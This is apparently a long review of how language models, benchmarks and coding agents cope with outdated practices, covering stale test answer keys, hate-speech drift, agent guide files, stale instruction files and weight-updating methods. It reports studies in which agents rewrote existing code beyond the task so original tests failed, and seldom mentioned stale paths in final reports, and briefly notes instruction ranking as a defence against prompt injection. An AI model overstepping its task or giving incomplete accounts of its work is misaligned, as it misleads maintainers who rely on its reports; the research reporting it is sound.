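A test of current practice can itself become outdated, and it then penalises models that have learned the new standard. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, saw this after training Qwen3-4B on current US cancer guidelines:

| Test | State of the answer key | Score before training | Score after training |
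| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer | Current | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | Guideline unchanged | 63.1 | 82.1 |
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | Largely outdated | 32.7 | 23.2 |

On its own, the last row would suggest that the training had damaged the model. The comparison isn't perfect, because SEER-Bench covers how far a cancer has spread and MedGUIDE covers other decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 85.1 on the outdated lung-cancer questions. Either the model still follows much of the old guidance, or more of the answer key remains valid than Huang and colleagues suggest.

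Legal tests go out of date in the same way. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined Thai court decisions and found that most cite law that has since changed. In the administrative courts, one judgment in six cites a now-repealed act. Outdated answers are hard to identify unless the test records which version of the law each answer relies on.

Safety tests can become outdated when the meanings of words change, as well as when rules do. Developers use collections of hateful and harmless posts to check whether a model can recognise hate speech, but new insults can appear after the posts are collected. In Britain, for example, "gammon", a cut of ham, became a political insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. They also replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word or a new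 use of an old one, keeping the sentence's meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of these sentences differently after the change.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings on these two tests with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. If the fixed benchmarks predicted how models handle changing language, the rankings would agree. Seven of the eight correlations were slightly negative and one was slightly positive, but all eight 90% confidence intervals included zero. With only 20 models, the study can't show that models with good scores on fixed benchmarks tend to handle changing language badly, but it does give developers reason not to assume that a high score on an old benchmark still means much.

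Most models in the study also appeared to get worse at finding hateful posts over the years. Much of this decline is probably due to hateful posts becoming rarer in the data, which lowers the F1 score for those posts even if a model's ability stays the same. FLAN-T5-small seems to have labelled every post harmless, and judging by its scores, the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. That change alone would account for about four-fifths of the drop in GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.60. A fair comparison between years needs the same proportion of hateful posts in each.

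### Safety rules that change after training

Companies also use automatic classifiers to decide which posts or chatbot answers to block. The traditional kind learns from examples that people have labelled according to a policy. If the company changes the policy, the classifier keeps applying the old one until someone relabels the examples and retrains it. A newer kind, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the written policy along with each piece of content it judges, so a company can change a rule by editing the policy text.

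A classifier that reads the policy can still apply outdated standards. If a word becomes an insult but the policy doesn't mention it, the classifier depends on what it learned in training. It may also apply a new rule incompletely, as the medical models did with revised guidelines.

*Hatevolution* allows a rough comparison between trained classifiers and general models given instructions, although none of them received a full written policy. On the posts sorted by year, GPT-4o had an average score of 0.71, against 0.63 for Perspective API, a trained commercial classifier. On the sentences with new words, Perspective API scored 0.71 and GPT-4o scored 0.66. Perspective API also changed its classification less often, on 2.9% of those sentences compared with 9.4% for GPT-4o. Neither approach was clearly better overall.

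A direct test would change one clause of a policy and use two sets of posts, one whose correct labels change with the clause and one whose labels don't. A classifier that follows the written policy should change its decisions only on the first set. A traditional classifier would give the same answers under both versions, so its errors on the first set after the change would show how much accuracy it loses without retraining.

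Developers also revise the rules for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Models that Anthropic had already trained keep the behaviour they learned under the old principles unless the company trains them further or puts new instructions in their prompts. Because companies keep older models available after releasing new ones, customers can be using models trained under different rules at the same time.

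Training a new model on the revised document may not remove every trace of the old one, since the model's other training text can include the earlier principles and years of discussion about them. To check, a tester could give the model requests that the old and new rules treat differently, with neither document in the prompt. The clearest experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on each version of the rules, and compare their answers. Comparing an older model with a newer one would not be enough, because they differ in many other ways. Only the developer can easily train the two copies. Testing would also be harder with a document that mostly gives reasons than with a list of rules, because people may disagree about what the reasons require in a particular case.

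## Giving the model current documentation at run time

Retrieval reduced the misuse of security interfaces, and it can also supply newer practices by adding current documentation to the model's prompt. It works on commercial models whose weights customers can't change, and a correction takes effect as soon as someone edits the source documentation.

Four steps have to succeed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to solve a least-squares problem in PyTorch:

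1. The model, or the software around it, detects that the task involves a changed practice. If the model remembers `torch.lstsq` and nothing looks wrong, it probably won't check.
2. The software fetches the current source. A web search may instead return the documentation for PyTorch 1.7, written before the deprecation.
3. The software places the relevant passage in the prompt. It may cut off a long page just before the warning that the arguments are now reversed.
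4. The model follows the passage. It may ignore the page, or adopt the new name and keep the old order of arguments.

Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps, which is part of the reason their results differ so widely.

### When the right page is already in the prompt

Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested only the fourth step in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 changed one, and 97 added one. They then asked 11 models with earlier training cutoffs to write a short program demonstrating each change. Every prompt briefly described the change, and in a second condition it also included the official documentation for the right function, so the models never had to search for anything.

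The *adoption rate* is the share of programs that made at least some use of the change. Another model, GPT-5 mini, classified the programs, and its labels matched human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The *executable rate* is the share of programs using the change that ran without an error on the exact version of the library. It leaves out programs that didn't use the change, so it overstates overall success. The last column below corrects for this by counting all 2,970 programs.

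| Help in the prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted the change and ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short note | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Note and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-review | 95.0% | 73.9% | 67% |

Ashik and colleagues report that the reasoning prompts raised the executable rate by 11%, a relative gain equal to about 7.5 percentage points. Asking a model to reason before writing accounted for only about 1.5 of those points. The rest came from self-review, in which the model checked its finished program for the old function, missing parameters and invented arguments, and rewrote the program if it found any.

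The models did worst on changed functions. With documentation, 58% of the programs that adopted the update ran for changed functions, compared with 77% for deprecated ones. A changed function keeps its name, so the models still tend to call it the old way, while many of the replacements for deprecated functions were already familiar to them. Documentation occasionally made results worse. CodeLlama-13B's executable rate on changed functions fell from 42% with the note alone to 14% with the full documentation, then rose to 64% with self-review.

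The researchers also sorted the 976 programs that still failed in the best set-up. The counts here come from their percentages, so some are approximate:

| Failure | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| **Did not adopt the change** | **195** |
| Left out what the note required | 82 |
| Used only the old interface | 32 |
| Mixed old and new interfaces | 24 |
| Invented an interface, or other | 57 |
| **Adopted the change but did not run** | **781** |
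| Error unrelated to the change | 374 |
| Wrong parameters | 208 |
| Wrong assumption about how the function behaves | 125 |
| Missing setup or unsuitable context | 74 |

In one failure of the first kind, the prompt described `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0. GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

Ashik and colleagues stress that outdated patterns persist, but only about 56 of the 976 failures, or 6%, clearly involved an old interface. Counting every omission as an outdated pattern raises the share to 14%, and some of the wrong parameters may also be outdated. Most of the other failures were ordinary programming errors or misreadings of the new documentation. The true failure rate is probably higher than the rate in the table, because a program that runs can still give a wrong answer, as happened with the reversed arguments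 in PyTorch.

These models were small or old by late 2026. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the eleventh was GPT-4o mini. Current models far more often write code that runs, but they may still apply a change incompletely, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with some revised medical guidelines.

Retrieval seems to reduce reliance on deprecated functions in particular. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. The gap between the two scores was 8.5 points for an unaided model and 3.7 points with retrieval, the smallest gap among the methods compared.

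### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A *context-memory conflict* occurs when text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Adding current documentation for a changed practice deliberately creates this conflict, and it works only if the model follows the prompt.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied these conflicts in *That's Deprecated!* using invented deprecation notices. They had a model solve a programming problem and recorded which functions it used. Then they gave it the same problem with a notice that one of those functions had been deprecated and removed from Python. They classed the new solution as based on memory if it still called the function, and as based on the prompt if it didn't.

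The largest model tested, Llama 3 8B, still called the "removed" function in about 83% of cases. In another version, the notice also named a replacement that supposedly worked in exactly the same way. The model then switched to the new function in 26% of solutions, compared with the 17% that had avoided the old function before. Naming the replacement therefore led to more attempts to switch, but the share of solutions that both switched and worked was 14% in both versions.

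Ignoring the notices was arguably sensible, since they were false and Python is unlikely to remove a function that so many programs depend on. A genuine notice about a specialised library should be more persuasive. The 75% adoption rate for short notes in the study by Ashik and colleagues is consistent with this, although their prompts also asked for the new function directly.

A prompt is also less likely to override a fact that appears often in training text. When Bae and colleagues put a false capital for a country in the prompt, Llama 3 8B still gave its original answer 99% of the time, but when they put in a false Olympic gold medallist, it gave the false name 77% of the time. Capitals appear far more often in training text than medallists do. By the same reasoning, a practice taught in thousands of tutorials should be harder to displace than an obscure one, which is unfortunate because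 common practices affect the most users.

To detect the conflict inside the model, the researchers next trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it began its answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would follow memory or the prompt. When trained and tested on code, it was almost always right in the later layers of the network, but it may partly have learned the wording of the notices, which followed fixed templates. A classifier trained on the questions about capitals and medallists and tested on code reached 80.65% accuracy in the best layer of the 8B model. Most layers were near chance (50%), so if these models have a general internal signal that the prompt contradicts their memory, it is weak.

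Finally, they tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity to push its answer one way or the other. Steering with the classifier trained on questions changed which source the 8B model's code followed in 12.6% of cases. Only a push towards the prompt helps with a stale norm, and that succeeded in 9.2%. The success rate never exceeded 24% on any task or model in the study. Steering also requires access to the weights, so for now it is more useful for research than for correcting outdated practices.

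### Google's test of a short guide

Google reported much better results in March 2026. Its newer Gemini models kept writing code for software development kits (SDKs, the libraries that programs use to call a company's service) that Google had replaced. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a short guide that named the current models and SDKs, showed sample code and linked to the documentation. Schmid and McDonald packaged the guide as a *skill*, a set of instructions that a coding agent can load when a task calls for it. The models could also download the linked pages.

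Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 117 prompts rose from 28.2% without the guide to 96.6% with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Two Gemini 3.0 models scored 6.8% without the guide and also did very well with it. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

Google ran this test of its own guide on its own models. The models with the guide also received a system prompt and two tools that the others lacked, so the guide may not account for the entire gain.

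Different scoring explains much of the gap between Google's 96.6% and the 66.36% in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. A program failed Google's test if it used an old SDK, but one that used the current SDK with an invented parameter could pass even though it would crash. Google's measure is therefore more like the adoption rate, which was already 93% for the older models once they had the documentation.

Google's task was also narrower. All 117 prompts depended on the same few replacements, which the guide stated explicitly, whereas the other study covered 270 separate changes, many of them to a single parameter. But Gemini 2.5 gained less than Gemini 3.1 on the same test, which scoring and task can't explain, so stronger models evidently make better use of a guide.

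### Getting the model to open the guide

An agent can load a guide on demand, as in Google's test, or developers can put instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Such a file is usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Vercel, the company behind the website framework Next.js, compared the two approaches on features too new for the models' training data. These are the results from Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*:

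| Set-up | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| No documentation | 53% |
| Guide available on demand | 53% |
| Guide on demand, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation always in the prompt | 100% |

The guide alone made no difference, largely because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. Explicitly telling the agent to use the guide raised its use to over 95%, but the results depended on the instruction's wording. In one test, the agent missed a necessary change to the project's settings when told to open the guide first, but made the change when told to explore the project first.

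The always-present file contained only an 8-kilobyte index of documentation pages stored in the project and an instruction to rely on those pages over training knowledge. The agent still had to open the pages it needed. The test was probably small, since all of Vercel's pass rates fit a set of 19 tasks. In that case, the improvement from 53% to 100% amounts to nine tasks.

A permanent reminder helps because, as Cipollone and colleagues argue, an agent otherwise looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. This is the most serious weakness of using retrieval to correct outdated practices, because the better a model has learned the old practice, the less likely it is to look up the new one.

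A simple program can do some of the detection using a register of changed norms. It searches the request and the project's files for the libraries and functions in the register, then adds the matching rows to the prompt, without relying on the model to detect that it needs them. This works well when the old practice has a recognisable name, but less well for a request like "write a program that signs files", which names no algorithm and could still lead the model to use RSA. To cover such requests, the register also needs to list the kinds of task in which an old practice tends to appear.

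More documentation does not always help. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 98 public guides on ten programming tasks, with four combinations of agent and model. It loaded every guide explicitly, so no agent could overlook it. With the guides, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the guides had no statistically significant effect. Ten tasks are too few to detect a modest effect for one guide, but the overall average is stronger evidence because it combines the results for all 98.

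Among the exceptions, the best guide, for a configuration library called Viper, raised scores by 17.7 points. In half the runs without it, agents wrote their own substitute instead of using the library. The worst guide, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered scores by 17.0 points because agents copied its templates even where the task required something else, such as putting files in a different place.

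Files that are always in the model's context have a similar record on ordinary work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found no general improvement in success, while the cost of running the models rose by more than 20% on average. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Most of the failures Khatri examined came from mistakes in designing or connecting the code, which more knowledge of the project would not have prevented.

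These results are compatible with Vercel's and Google's. Both companies chose tasks that required something the models did not know or did not use by default, while the other studies mostly used ordinary programming tasks, where the models already knew enough. A guide should therefore focus on practices that have changed and that the model gets wrong without help. A team can find those by running each task with and without the guide.

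Google now recommends combining the two approaches. A short file, loaded in every session, names the current SDK and contains instructions to avoid the old ones and consult a live documentation server before writing any Gemini code. Longer guides load only when needed. According to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, an agent initially reads only a description of about 100 tokens for each guide, so 50 guides would take up about 5,000 tokens at startup. The short file doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply either. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a finding by McMillan that agents follow their instructions less closely as a session goes on.

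### When the guide itself is out of date

Someone has to keep a guide current. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update Google's guide by hand, and that old copies could eventually do "more harm than good". *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists a related mistake, in which a developer has an agent generate the instruction file and never reviews it.

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) searched the instruction files of 356 public projects for names that were in the code when the file was first added but had since disappeared. It flagged at least one such name in 23.0% of the projects, and only one in most of those. When one author checked 50 flagged names by hand, only 32 (64%) were genuine. These false matches may make the 23.0% too high, but the method also missed anything added to a file after its first version, and it didn't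 look for outdated advice.

A single outdated line in the documentation can mislead a model. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which an old specification for a combat system still listed data fields that the developers had replaced. An agent followed the specification and sent the damage calculations through a deprecated part of the code. The model could have made this mistake without learning the old practice in training, because the specification supplied it.

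Recent agents follow such files closely. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol added a feature, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, GPT-6 Sol also rewrote older code so that it followed the file, and in 17 of those 20 runs the original tests then failed.

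Bae and colleagues found almost the opposite with Llama 3, which mostly ignored its prompt. The instructions differed as well as the models, and a team's choice of convention is more believable than the removal of a basic Python function. Still, a strong current agent that follows outdated instructions may now be a bigger danger than one that ignores its instructions.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how agents receive information. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. If that explanation is right, an old line in the instruction file could also override a documentation page published that morning, because pages the agent fetches are tool output too.

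They addressed this by adding one sentence to the user's own settings, instructing agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

That sentence could backfire when the code is the outdated part. The experiment always treated the file as the stale source, although nothing in the projects showed whether the file or the code was older. A team moving from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq` has the opposite problem, since it writes a new rule because its code is old. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would probably keep copying the old call, which models already tend to do when old code surrounds the task. The team could date the rule and state that existing code does not follow it yet.

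Some stale instructions do little visible damage and are therefore easy to miss. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three real outdated lines from public projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each line left alone, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs. What changed was the work along the way:

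| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path |
| --- | --- |
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when their task involved it. Every bug fix ends with a test, so nearly every run used the old test command, but no task required the file in the third case. The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the system reported success because the agents shortened the output with another command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet recovered each time but needed about two extra steps per run.

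Correcting the line stopped all use of the old path. Deleting it was less effective, because agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs of the component procedure. No agent repaired the instruction file, and the final message mentioned the problem in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. Mehtiyev and colleagues had asked only for a bug fix, so the agents were not disobeying. But a maintainer who saw only the finished fix would usually not learn that the file needed correcting, and agents would read the same outdated line in the next session.

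A page can become outdated during the session in which an agent fetched it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives the example of an agent that read that a shop offered free shipping on orders above 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the old figure was still in the agent's prompt, so it said an order of 60 did not qualify. Official guidance rarely changes within an hour, but agents that run for days should fetch important sources again before acting on them.

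The most reliable way to keep a guide current is to distribute it with the product it describes. Next.js now includes its documentation in the software package, so a project that installs a new version also gets the matching pages. The development tool also rewrites its own section of `AGENTS.md`, which tells agents to read those pages before writing code and to heed deprecation notices. Version 16.3 kept the bundled pages and retired the tools for looking up the same kind of information on a server. When guides are separate from the product, someone has to test them. Google Cloud tests its whole library of guides every week, comparing agents with and without each one.

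Medicine and law have no equivalent of a software package that updates the guidance along with the thing it governs. A hospital or law firm has to record when each version of a rule applied and filter searches by date, as Prior and colleagues did with German statutes. Without the filter, a search by topic can easily return an outdated version, which uses nearly the same words as the current one and has had longer to collect links and citations.

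## Updating the weights by fine-tuning, editing and continued training

A guide helps only if it is in the prompt and the model follows it. Anyone who can change a model's weights can try to correct the default instead, so that the model writes `torch.linalg.lstsq` without a guide. For most commercial models, only the vendor has full access to the weights.

If a practice changed well before the model's training cutoff, further training only has to make the model prefer the replacement. If the change came later, further training has to teach the model the new practice.

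### Getting a model to use its newest knowledge

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of these jobs, which they called "temporal alignment". They had GPT-4 turn Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. A typical question is who most recently won the Stanley Cup, the North American ice hockey trophy. Llama 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

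They tried three ways to move Llama 2 towards 2022:

1. **Dated prompts.** The prompt names the year and includes five example questions with that year's answers.
2. **Fine-tuning to a target year.** The model trains on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no dates. The researchers chose questions that the model could already answer at least partly, so that training would bring out old knowledge instead of adding facts.
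3. **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each training question, the researchers worked backwards from 2022 to the latest year whose answer the model could produce, and trained it to give that year and that answer.

They scored answers with F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Plain F1 for 2022 treats an outdated answer like any other wrong answer, so they added a decayed score that gives partial credit for answers that used to be right:

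decayed score for year *j* = the highest value, over all years *i*, of F1(answer, truth in year *i*) × 0.8^|*i* − *j*|

If the target is 2022 and the model names a team that won only in 2019, the answer matches the 2019 winner perfectly but is three years off, so it scores 1 × 0.8³ = 0.512. A team that won only in 2012 would score 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, and a team that never won would score zero, provided its name shares no words with a winner's.

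These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, out of 100:

| Method | F1 for 2022 | Decayed score for 2022 | Best F1 for any year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Dated prompt | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report a gain of up to 62% from fine-tuning, a relative rise from 17.2 to 27.9. Stating the date in the prompt achieved nearly all of that gain without any training, so fine-tuning mainly saves users from mentioning the date.

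Two checks suggest that the fine-tuning really did shift the model towards newer knowledge. Training on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not move the model towards the present, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. The gain was also no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. But fine-tuning did not overcome the shortage of recent text. The model was easier to move to 2019 than to 2022, and after fine-tuning its answers still matched some other year far better than 2022. (The last column of the table exaggerates this, because it takes the best of 24 chances to match.)

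Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, got similar results by steering Llama 2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read a year, in some versions subtracted its activity for the word "recent", and added the result to its activity while it answered a question. The smallest Llama 2 normally named Yoshihide Suga as the current prime minister of Japan, but correctly named Fumio Kishida when steered towards 2022. They also point out that the scoring is flawed because, when the correct answer is a year, any other year this century earns about half marks.

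Llama 2 is now very old, and tests on newer models mostly measure the problem without trying these remedies. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave the present-day answer to 23–58% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 17–50% for Llama 2 7B. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that eight newer models often gave the current answer with the wrong dates. Requiring both to be right lowered their scores on Wikipedia questions by an average of 21.7%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a later method by Park and colleagues that avoids training by putting correct facts from neighbouring years in the prompt. In the test on Vietnamese addresses, a date in the question also helped much newer models, so training them for this purpose may be unnecessary.

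It is unclear whether any of this carries over from facts to practices. Zhao and colleagues tested only short answers and list that as a limitation. Text about a Stanley Cup winner nearly always gives the year, so a model can learn which answer belongs to which date, but a tutorial that calls `torch.lstsq` may contain no date. In *LibEvoBench*, telling models the library version did not improve their code. Attempts to shift the year that a model treats as current mostly changed either its stated year or its verb tenses, but not both.

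To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model a general preference for newer practices or only a list of replacements, researchers could fine-tune it on current calls from half the libraries in a register, then count the deprecated calls it writes for each half. A drop in both halves would mean the model had learned the general preference, while a drop in only the first half would mean it had learned the list.

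### Teaching a new interface from documentation or examples

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeUpdateArena* that training a model on documentation barely works for teaching it a practice newer than its cutoff. They invented 161 changes to 54 Python functions, so no model could have seen them before. One change adds a `reverse` option to a NumPy sorting function. They taught three small models one change at a time, then set tasks that required it, with no documentation in the prompt. A program counted as a success only if it passed the tests with the changed function and failed at least one with the original.

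The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, were:

| Help | Success on the new tasks | Score on unrelated coding tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2% | 67.1% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 11.8% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on documentation | 3.6% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 29.4% | 37.3% |

The model learned far more from two worked examples of the change, each repeated once and mixed with examples of another change, than from the documentation. But training on these examples also removed nearly half of its general coding ability. The previous version of the same model improved almost as much, with no loss on its first attempts at the unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a developer can't assume that a training recipe that was safe for one model will be safe for a similar one.

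These models were small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from the same year, succeeded on 58.7% of the tasks with the documentation in its prompt, twice the best fine-tuned result. The advantage of worked examples over a prompt may therefore apply mainly to models that make poor use of the documentation they are given.

In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained five models of about seven billion parameters on real changes to 220 functions in six Python libraries, then tested how well the models filled in the arguments of each updated call. Using more than about ten examples per function added little. With its best training method, each model produced arguments closer to the correct text than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without this training. The scores were still only 24 to 32 out of 100, but they measure word sequences shared with the reference answer, so they also penalise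 correct code that is written differently.

Most of the trained models kept at least 90% of their score on general coding tasks. However, DeepSeek-Coder's first-attempt score on multiple-choice questions about the updates fell from 31% to below 8% because it stopped following the instructions for how to answer. Testing only its ability to write code would have missed this.

### Editing one call at a time

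Model editing is meant to be a smaller intervention that corrects one call and leaves everything else unchanged. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* tested ten editing methods on three code models with one to three billion parameters. Its benchmark, EDAPIBench, combines the 145 pairs of deprecated and newer calls from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* with real functions that use the newer calls. The researchers cut each function off before the call and kept only the cases in which the model wrote the deprecated version in all three attempts. This left 82 pairs and 905 to 1,401 cases per model.

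Each edit trains the model on one unfinished function and its correct next line. The benchmark then measures four things:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the model now writes the current call in that function.
- **Generalization:** whether it does so after GPT-4.1 has rewritten the surrounding code without changing what it does.
- **Portability:** whether it does so in a different real function that used to produce the same deprecated call.
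- **Specificity:** whether it makes the same calls as before in similar-looking code that involves neither version.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B with one or two methods of each type, as percentages of cases:

| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization | Portability | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
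| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| MALMEN | 53.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 61.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

MEMIT finds where a model stores a fact and rewrites it there. It assumes that the fact has a clear subject, relation and object, as in "the capital of France is Paris", but a half-written function has no such structure. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the correction separately, applying it when a new input is nearly the same as the original. It therefore works almost perfectly on the original function but hardly at all on a reworded one. MALMEN trains a second network to predict how the weights should change, and its results are mediocre on every measure.

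AdaLoRA is a form of *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. AdaLoRA gives more of the adjustment to the layers that matter most. Its updates carried over to the most new contexts, but they also changed half of the unrelated calls. Plain LoRA did far worse, with a specificity of 5.5% and hardly any recognisable output. Other researchers have used LoRA successfully with much lower learning rates, so the settings, rather than the method, may explain the poor results.

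The study's own method, AdaLoRA-L, limits the damage by editing fewer layers. It scores each layer by averaging the squared gradients of the loss on the correct call. A high score means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect whether the model writes that call. Layers with high scores for every function presumably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. It then edits only the remaining layers with the highest scores for the function in question. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it froze eight of 36 layers and edited another eight. Specificity rose from 49.2% to 88.1%. The model's score on a general coding test fell from 46.9% to 46.3%, whereas AdaLoRA lowered it to 36.6%.

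An edit that changes about 11 in every 100 unrelated calls is still not very local. The measure counts any difference, so the new calls aren't necessarily wrong, and the researchers deliberately chose code that resembled the edited function. But a register can have hundreds of rows, and the specificity figure is no reason to expect hundreds of such edits to be harmless.

The portability figure also measures only whether the function's name is right. With AdaLoRA-L, the model wrote the right name in 74.3% of new contexts but reproduced the entire expected line in 21.4%. Some of the other lines were probably valid, since programmers can choose different arguments. For a change like PyTorch's reversed arguments, though, a call with the right name can still be wrong.

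### Training a model to follow update notes

A model that is taught each change separately has to be trained again whenever a library changes. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach the general skill of applying a change described in the prompt. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

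The researchers collected about 2,000 examples from the release notes of data-science libraries. GPT-4 wrote old and new versions of each piece of code, and experts checked the results. During training, the model received the old code with a note about the change and had to write the new version. Its code scored −2 if the syntax was invalid and otherwise between −1.5 and 2, depending on how closely it resembled the reference.

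Rewarding similarity to the reference worked much better than requiring an exact match. On the *CodeUpdateArena* tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's success by 7.4 points, against 1.1 for exact matching. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task. If none matches the reference exactly, the exact-match reward gives all the valid attempts the same score, so the model can't learn which one came closest.

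A different reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the same model's success rate from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above that of an untrained reasoning model more than four times its size. The model's score on general coding tasks fell by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised the success rate by only 2.1 points and lowered the general coding score by more than 11. These success rates are much higher than those of Liu and colleagues because every prompt included the update note and any working program counted, whether or not it used the changed function.

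Before training, the model often ignored the note or missed a new parameter. After training, most of the remaining failures were unrelated to the change, such as getting the physics wrong in a pendulum simulation. The trained model could also combine notes. When the prompt described both of PyTorch's replacements for `torch.gels`, the model used the newer one, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, instead of `torch.lstsq`. On 20 questions that each involved several changes, its success rate rose from 35% to 60%.

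Training a model once to follow its prompt over its memory can help with changes that haven't happened yet, which the other methods can't do. But the model still needs an accurate note in its prompt. The training could also make it more likely to follow an outdated note, and current coding agents already follow stale instruction files about 90% of the time. It therefore makes most sense for small models that tend to ignore documentation.

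### Continued pretraining on newer text

*Continued pretraining* resumes a model's original next-word training on newer text. It needs no list of changes, because the model learns from whatever the new text contains. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried it on six open models with one to eight billion parameters. They used educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, mostly between March 2024 and June 2025. The main set held six billion tokens of the highest-rated pages, and a broader set held 40 billion.

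The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rose over the first 500 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak. The researchers tested the models on questions from daily news, grouped by whether the events came before or after each model's cutoff. Five of the six models improved on the newer events, and five improved on the older ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.043 for newer events and 0.027 for older ones.

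Those averages conceal many changes in both directions. The next table shows the percentage of true-or-false questions that each model got right only after the extra training ("gained") or only before it ("lost"):

| Model | Newer events: gained | Newer events: lost | Older events: gained | Older events: lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
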